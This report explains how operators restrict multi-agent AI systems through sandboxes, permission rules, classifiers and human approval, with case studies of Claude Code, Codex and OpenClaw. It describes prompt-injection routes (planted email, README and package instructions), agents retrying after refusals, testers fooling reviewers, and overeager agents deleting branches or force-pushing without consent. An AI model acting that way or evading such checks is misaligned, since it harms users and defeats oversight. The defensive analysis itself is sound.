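# Guardrails, permissions and monitoring for multi-agent AI systems on personal computers, in organisations and in critical infrastructure

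## What multi-agent systems are and how they are restricted

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it plan a step, act on a computer, observe the result and repeat. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. Companies and individuals use these systems to write code, search the web, sort email and process documents. The agents need access to files, accounts and networks to do this work, but with that access they can also delete files, misuse accounts or send out private data.

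Operators limit agents in layers. Rules set which tools and data an agent may use, software checks its actions and restricts what its commands can affect, and a person approves the riskier steps. Operators use logs and stop switches to detect and halt anything the other layers miss. Several of these ideas come from the shared computers of the 1970s. Language models make agents harder to restrict because they take instructions as ordinary text, and strangers can write some of that text.

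### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. The scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. The model itself only produces text, so to open a file or run a program it must output a request for the harness to do so, which is known as a tool call.

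*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a user who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the limits on commands, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with a tool call for a command that prints the README's contents. Codex runs the command on the user's computer, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can then make more calls, hundreds of them on a big job. When it returns an ordinary message with no tool call (here, that it has added the diagram), the turn ends and the user can reply.

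Nothing happened on the user's computer until Codex acted on the model's request, so that step is the natural place for software to inspect or refuse a call. The trace also shows a weakness, because the README's contents went into the same prompt as the user's request, and anyone may have written the README.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in a web page, file or message, worded so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because the agent reads the email as part of its normal work. Codex labels the items in its prompt by role so that the model gives the developer's text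 more weight than the user's. Such labels make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but they don't prevent it.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

A tool call can also start another agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's question, saves a plan and creates sub-agents to search different parts of the subject at once. Each sub-agent receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. It runs its own loop with its own prompt and returns its findings. The lead agent then combines the findings or creates more sub-agents to fill the gaps.

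On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Delegation also caused failures that a single agent cannot have. Early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent passed on the short instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also had to wait for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked.

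Agents can influence one another without an orchestrator. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system as a link, since one agent can write what another later reads. In mid-2026 they consulted selected companies rather than conducting a survey. These companies seldom connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools, but their agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Links can also extend outside a company, to partners under agreed rules or to agents under no common governance.

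### Limits in the prompt and limits outside it

To reduce surplus sub-agents, Anthropic added guidance to the prompt to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten agents only for complex research. This lowers the typical number of sub-agents but doesn't guarantee a maximum, because the model may misjudge the question or follow planted instructions. Reid and colleagues list a different control, a platform limit on how many sub-agents can run at once. While that many are running, the platform won't start another, whatever the model outputs.

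Most controls on agents are either restrictions enforced by software or instructions given to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. The same restriction is often both stated in the prompt and enforced by software. Codex, for example, describes its sandbox in the prompt, which can keep the model from trying some commands that would fail, and the sandbox confines those commands separately. A sentence such as "never touch the payroll folder" is worth having in a prompt, but it gives no security if the agent's account can open the folder.

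### The layers and where they act

The table shows where each layer sits in the loop and what it could do in the README task if the README contained a planted instruction to upload the user's passwords.

| Layer | Where it acts | Effect in the README task |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | On text before the model reads it | Flags or removes the planted instruction |
| Permission rules | On a tool call, by tool, file or destination | Refuse to open the password file |
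| Check before each action | On one particular call, in its context | Finds that an upload has nothing to do with a diagram |
| Sandbox | On a command while it runs | Blocks the connection to an unknown site |
| Human approval | Between the call and its execution | Shows the user the upload and waits |
| Logging and monitoring | During and after the task | Record the calls and raise an alert |
| Shutdown and recovery | After a fault appears | Stop the agent, restore the file, replace the passwords |

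Input screening is the hardest control to get right, because it has to recognise an attack by its wording, which an attacker can change. The Australian Signals Directorate says that input controls can partially mitigate the common risks.

Permission rules are more predictable, but they can leave gaps. In Claude Code, they allow a tool, forbid it or make the program ask first. The University of Vermont notes in its advice on Claude Code that the agent can reach the same file through its built-in reading tool or through a program such as Python that it starts from the command line. A rule for one does not automatically cover the other.

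A sandbox closes part of that gap because it confines running programs, whichever command started them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one that sends all network traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains the agent can contact. Anthropic's claim that this fully isolates even a successful prompt injection is too strong as a general statement, because planted text could still make the agent damage files inside the sandbox or send data to an approved domain. A sandbox also may not cover every tool the agent uses. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applied only to its own command-line tool in January 2026, and tools that users connected from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

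A fixed rule, a second model or a person can check each call before the agent acts. The second model compares the call with the task and the organisation's policy. The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A person who has to approve everything soon stops reading, so human approval works only if the other layers keep the number of requests down.

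Logs let a monitor notice a harmful pattern in calls that look harmless individually, and they let people reconstruct what happened, provided that the agent cannot edit them, but they don't stop anything by themselves. In a multi-agent system, sub-agents may keep running after someone stops the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal down to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. Recovery then depends on whether anyone saved an earlier state to restore.

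### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The damage from a failed check depends on what the agent had access to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for computers that many people share. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. Someone who fools the reservations clerk therefore does not get the list. By the same reasoning, an agent that edits a README needs access to one project folder and no access to email.

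Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and they distrusted schemes that saved time by reusing an earlier approval. Their concern still applies to agents, which may run for hours. An approval from the first minute may no longer be appropriate given what the agent is now doing or whose text it has since read.

Even a program with narrow rights can be made to use them for a user who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells, with slight changes, the story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, and the operators had given it the right to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.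 Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to touch the billing file, and the compiler had no bug in the ordinary sense. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's request, which it could not keep apart. A narrower licence, covering only the statistics file, would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output file and overwritten it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket to a particular object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, the compiler holds its own ticket for the statistics file, and each write uses the matching ticket. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

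Language-model agents have a worse version of this problem because they can treat any text they read as a request. An email agent can send mail on its owner's behalf and also reads strangers' messages. If a message induces it to forward the owner's files, the mail server receives what looks like a legitimate request from a legitimate account. An agent without access to a resource can also ask an agent that has it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad rights over contracts and payments. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log attributes these actions to the trusted agent.

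### What the same mistake costs in different places

An agent can send a correct command to the wrong target. In a scratch folder, which holds only temporary copies, this mistake deletes files that the agent can recreate in a minute, and nobody else notices. On a personal laptop, the same mistake may delete years of photographs or send a private document to the wrong person, and most of the harm falls on one household. The owner can restore the photographs if there is a backup, but cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read the document.

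In a company's payment system, a mistake may affect hundreds of suppliers or employees. The company can cancel the transfers until the bank completes them, but after that it has to ask for the money back. At a water pump, a wrong setting can leave a district short of water or overfill a tank, possibly within minutes, and restoring the old setting does not repair flood damage.

The pump belongs to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Information technology (IT), such as the laptop and the payment system, stores and processes information. A compromised IT server can often go offline while people restore it from a backup. But there may be no safe time to stop physical equipment, so even the shutdown layer needs a plan for what the process will do after the agent is shut down.

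These cases differ in whether anyone can reverse the action, how many people it affects, and how much time remains to step in. These differences also indicate which layer of protection can help. Recovery is enough for the scratch folder. When harm is quick and permanent, a log and an alert come too late, so the protection has to act before the command runs or deny the agent access altogether.

### The arithmetic of layers

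A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. The combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second check also lets through. If two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous actions, the first lets 100 through. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If the second misses half of the 100, the rate is 5%, and if it misses all 100, the rate stays at 10%.

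Adding checks also increases false alarms. Two independent checks that each block 5% of harmless actions together block 9.75%. Somebody has to deal with those refusals, and an operator who finds them tiresome may switch a check off.

Even if guardrails let through only 1% of attempts at a dangerous action, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63%. An agent can make repeated attempts because it works in a loop and can try another route after a refusal, and a multi-agent system can make many attempts at once.

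It is hard to make two checks independent when both are language models. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from general test questions, so it does not directly measure how security checks perform. It also covers only cases where both models were wrong, whereas calculating the combined miss rate requires the probability that the second fails when the first has failed. It is still a reason to doubt that a second model, perhaps with the same training and a similar prompt, will catch nine in ten of the cases the first one misses.

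Checks of different kinds are more likely to be independent. A sandbox blocks connections based on their destination, so wording that fools a model-based check has no effect on the sandbox. Both can still fail together, for instance when an administrator approves the attacker's site in settings they share.

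## Coding agents on a developer's computer: Claude Code's permission system

Claude Code works on the developer's own computer, where it can often reach saved passwords, private files and code shared across a company. Its first safeguard was to ask the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. During 2026, Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a second model and published tests comparing that model with the people who used to make them.

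### From manual prompts to auto mode

A developer using Claude Code may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's engineers describe approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Users could avoid the prompts in two ways. They could run commands in a sandbox, but a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability and doesn't suit work that needs the network or the rest of the machine. Or they could start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off the prompts without adding another safeguard.

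Many users chose the flag or something close to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files and open connections itself.

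Auto mode is a compromise between asking the user to approve every action and never asking. A classifier, in this case a language model used only to allow or block calls, reviews the riskier ones in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. It reached individual Pro subscribers in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

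On 28 September Anthropic extended the auto mode default to every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow a week later. Some scripts that run Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard had also begun to start in auto mode, but since a release of 16 October all such scripts start in manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise. Claude Code then refuses any call that would need an answer, except those the operator has approved in advance.

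### One action, step by step

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude Code first compares such a call with the allow, deny and ask rules that the user and the organisation have set. If a rule matches, Claude Code usually follows it without further checks, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as those for all shell commands or all Python programs, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. A narrow allow rule, such as one for a single test command, still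 applies.

If no rule matches, Claude Code runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without further review. The user can inspect and reverse these edits with version control, software that records each change to a project. Edits to some files in the folder do need further review, including the project's version history and Claude Code's own settings, because such edits could destroy the record of changes or loosen the agent's limits.

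Listing the branches changes nothing, so it can go ahead at this point. The deletion goes to the classifier, as do most other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and requests to start a sub-agent. Claude Code handles commands differently if it recognises them as deleting something like the whole home folder. In a terminal, it prompts the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

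The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter doesn't flag the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls never reach this second stage, so checking them takes little time or money.

At that stage the classifier checks the call against a list of things to block. In March the list had more than twenty rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and bypassing review. The classifier then looks for exceptions, such as installing a software package that the project already declares, and for the user's consent. It has to judge what a command will do rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier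 evaluates the script.

The classifier's hardest task is judging whether the user has consented to an action. Its instructions require the user to have authorised the action itself, not just a goal it would serve. If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block deletions on the shared server, because the user did not mention the server and the deletions may be irreversible. A force-push overwrites a branch's shared history, and under the current rules the user has to name the branch to permit one. Even "you can force-push" is too vague. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, stay blocked whatever the user writes, and anyone who wants them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

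When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and the reason as the call's result. The agent can then delete only the local branches or ask the user what to do. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. The session limit applies even if the agent mixes refused calls with harmless ones and so never reaches three in a row.

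When an allowed call returns text, such as a web page or a file, a separate probe scans it for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the text looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for, but does not remove the text.

### What the classifier reads

When first released, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic withheld the explanations because they could lead the classifier to allow a bad action. For example, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the user.

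An attacker's text normally enters through tool results, so leaving them out of the classifier's input protects it from prompt injection. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still judge the call because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent to an outside site. To succeed, the attacker has to get past the probe and mislead the agent into making a call that looks harmless to the classifier, which has read none of the attacker's text.

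The restriction also withholds useful information from the classifier. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. When Anthropic tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

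Anthropic now also gives the classifier the project's standing instructions, a file called CLAUDE.md, and leaves out simple file reads and searches. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. For a code upload, it also reports whether the destination is public or private. The agent cannot distort these facts because the program supplies them.

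A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If the condensed version leaves out the user's message, the classifier no longer enforces the limit. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is condensed.

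### Handing work to a sub-agent

Sub-agents make it harder to establish what the user has consented to. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to delete the test database and rebuild it. In the sub-agent's record, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that checked only that record would treat the orchestrator's guess about what the user wanted as a request from the user, with the user's authority. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

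Claude Code therefore runs a classifier before the sub-agent starts, while the record still separates what the user asked for from what the orchestrator chose. The classifier can refuse the delegation. While the sub-agent works, each of its calls goes through the same steps as the orchestrator's calls. Setting a looser permission mode in the sub-agent's configuration file has no effect.

The last check comes when the sub-agent finishes, because it may have started with a harmless task and then read a page with planted instructions. The classifier reviews the sub-agent's actions and final report before the orchestrator reads the report. If it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a security warning to the top of the report but still delivers it. This keeps useful work from being wasted, but it leaves the orchestrator to decide what to do with the report, and planted text in the report could mislead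 the orchestrator too. The check also cannot undo anything the sub-agent has already done.

Anthropic has since tightened controls on other communication between agents. The classifier reviews each message between agents before Claude Code delivers it, although the default rules allow ordinary messages between agents on the same job. Since 18 September, Claude Code has also indented sub-agents' results under a header that labels them as sub-agent results, so that text in a result cannot be mistaken for an instruction from the session itself.

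### The March tests

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
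|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If ten out of 10,000 calls were dangerous in the way the 52 overeager actions were, the full classifier would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls and miss 1.7 of the ten dangerous ones. Roughly five in six of its 48 or so blocks would be mistakes. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless calls and miss 0.7 dangerous ones. The reasoning stage therefore prevents some 810 false blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through.

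A person would be exhausted by five false alarms for every correct one, but here the agent handles them, usually by finding another way to do the job. The figure of ten dangerous calls is an assumption. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would still block about 40 harmless ones, and the expected number of misses would fall to 0.17.

The 17% rate is the most informative of the three because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set and used it to compare options for what the classifier reads, so the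 rate on new cases could be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user wrote "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of the next similar one, the kind of reuse that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. The requirement to name the branch is meant to prevent this error. Anthropic's August post gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the requirement's effect on the 17% miss rate is unknown.

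The miss rate is also why the limit on refusals matters. With a 17% miss rate, an agent that made three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, and one that made 20 would have a 98% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier tends to give the same answer to similar commands, but an agent that keeps rephrasing does get more chances. In March, Claude Code shut down unattended runs that reached the limit. The current documentation says that it refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer ends those runs.

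### People compared with the classifier

A miss rate of 17% looks better when compared with how well people do. For the August announcement, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

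The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
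| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person as a second check would have lowered the classifier's miss rate only from 11.0% (116 commands) to 10.4% (110 commands). If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, but they caught only six. The commands that the classifier missed were harder than average for people too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work.

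That result applies to people who have to answer every prompt. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People might do much better if they got only one or two prompts a day, each already marked as doubtful, but the study did not test this. Claude Code's users do read some requests more closely than others, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts.

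The testers probably did worse than working developers would have, because they had no project of their own to lose and were paid to finish a task. The swapped command was also unrelated to what the agent was doing, which may have made it easier for the classifier to catch, since the classifier is designed to compare an action with the user's request. An overeager deletion that arises from the user's request is harder to judge. The miss rate was 17% in March and 11% here, which fits that explanation, though both the commands and the classifier had changed in between.

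Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate can't distinguish careful users from careless ones unless one also knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. If 97% of prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rate is therefore weaker support than it appears for the reply Anthropic would make to doubts about the testers, which is that real users seem to click through as well. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% over a session is better evidence of fatigue, because the commands they faced were dangerous throughout.

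### Real sessions and planted attacks

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The model scored how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of seven or more meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a working company's database. Harm at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

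This comparison uses data from users rather than hired testers, but the users chose their own mode, probably based on the work they were doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same when Claude comments on colleagues' code. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because more of those sessions involve systems where such accidents can happen.

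The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share of serious cases would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the rate of harm across all use. Still, the gap held at every severity level Anthropic examined, which is some reason to take it seriously.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic the attacks that got through, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets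 of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% somewhat understates the miss rate for new attacks, since Anthropic had worked on some of the attacks included in it, but the improvement on the unseen attacks is evidence that the changes carried over to new cases.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which text was planted to make the agent steal data, commit fraud or phish for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with a similar automatic reviewer, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

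The same test gives little evidence about auto mode itself, because the latest Claude models ignored nearly all the attacks on their own. With every permission check turned off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left almost nothing for the classifier and the probe to stop. For Codex, OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. That is a larger drop in the success rate than the test could have shown for auto mode.

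The comparison between the companies has other limits. The attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model, and the effect of this on each newer model is unknown. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in the companies' browser extensions. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published, but the test did not cover it. The 720 attempts reused the same 72 scenarios, so a type of attack that succeeds in one scenario out of 50 could easily be absent from the set.

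Anthropic funded or carried out nearly all of this work, and it benefits when people let Claude run longer without interruption. Despite its headline figures, it still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. The evidence for auto mode is strongest for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts or approve them without reading them.

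### Codex: a sandbox first, then a reviewer

OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, relies first on limits enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these limits usually confine Codex's commands to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Within the limits, Codex can read files, edit the project and run local programs without asking. It needs approval only to go beyond them.

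OpenAI saw the same approval fatigue as Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switched to a mode with no limits, approved commands they did not understand, or allowed every command beginning with "python". In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether to approve requests to leave the sandbox. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

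Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts, caused by prompt injection, to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but the companies have not tested their reviewers on the same set of actions.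 OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic's came from real sessions and may well have been subtler.

The designs differ in how much harm a reviewer's mistake can do. In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox alone contains about 93% of actions, so the reviewer's errors affect only the rest. In Claude Code the sandbox is optional. A user who runs auto mode without it depends on the classifier for every shell command that no rule covers, and a command wrongly allowed can reach whatever the user's account can reach. But Codex's reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can destroy uncommitted work in the project folder without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there or write a request that looks innocent, and that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

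The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He also gives an example that would be difficult for either reviewer. A third-party package contains instructions telling the agent to fetch model files with a second package before it runs the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The command looks like ordinary test preparation, and the reviewer has not read the code that does the harm.

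A network limit works better here, as long as it still applies after the approval. When Codex's reviewer grants a request to run a command outside the sandbox, the package runs without the sandbox's limits. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, the agent must list the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list with the command, and the sandbox opens only those sites for that one command. The malicious package could then download its files but could not send the data to an unlisted address. It could still send data to a listed site or damage files in the project. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm in the wrong hands. Limiting credentials to one task is one way to do this.

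## Personal agents on people's own machines: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 January 2026. Users have it reorganise email, manage schedules and book flights, and some have given it a credit card, according to Sims in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*.

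The central program, the Gateway, runs on a Windows, macOS or Linux machine. It takes messages from services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage, passes them to a language model of the user's choice, and carries out the model's tool calls. These calls can run commands, read and write files, or operate a web browser. The Gateway can also run commands on other computers that the user pairs with it. One Gateway can host several agents, and an agent can start sub-agents or schedule jobs that continue after the chat has ended.

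Willison, the developer who doubted the tests of auto mode, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to act on the outside world. Padmanabhan notes that OpenClaw has all three. An assistant that handles someone's email can hardly work without the first two.

### The owner as administrator

An OpenClaw owner uses the agent, sets its limits and reviews its logs alone, whereas a company may divide these jobs among three people. According to its documentation, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per Gateway and does not guarantee that people who share an agent are protected from one another. Some owners also run OpenClaw on work computers without telling their employer.

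An OpenClaw agent can request lasting changes to its own configuration, and nobody but the owner is there to review them. Under full access, the default, the software makes any change of a permitted type without asking the owner, while a more restricted agent needs a person's approval. Claude Code, by contrast, sends edits to its own settings for review even in auto mode.

The owner also has to install security fixes. In February 2026 the security company Oasis found a serious flaw that let a malicious website take control of the agent if the owner merely visited the site. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, but it protected only those who updated. OpenClaw has a command that audits the settings and repairs some of them, but it reports to the person who chose those settings, who may not know which findings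 matter.

### What is on by default

OpenClaw's default protections limit who can give the agent orders much more than they limit what the agent can do. The table combines the defaults given in OpenClaw's *Security*, *Exec approvals*, *Sandboxing* and *Tool and agent permissions*, in versions from July to November 2026.

| Protection | Default | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer | On | Ready-made container versions accept outside connections |
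| Unknown senders must pair before the agent handles their messages | On for most chat services | A few workplace services trust every member |
| Only listed groups can use the agent | On | A few workplace services differ |
| The owner approves shell commands | Off | Commands run with the rights of OpenClaw's account |
| Tools run in a sandbox | Off | The Gateway stays outside even when the sandbox is on |
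| A warning appears before an add-on installs from a new source | On | Packages from the project's own catalogue are exempt |
| A program chosen by the owner vets each add-on | Off | The owner has to supply the program |
| Messages stay within the chat service where the request began | Off | The agent can send to any connected service |

Pairing sends a stranger a code, which the owner then approves. In April the codes expired after an hour and each chat service could have only three requests waiting, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Pairing keeps strangers from instructing the agent directly, but it doesn't protect against instructions planted in a stranger's email.

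The owner can choose among five modes for shell commands. `deny` blocks them all, and `allowlist` runs only those on a list. `ask` prompts the owner about anything not on the list, while `auto` sends most of those cases to a reviewing model first. That model can allow a command once if the risk is low or medium, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to the owner. `full` runs commands without the usual prompts, and OpenClaw calls it "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups".

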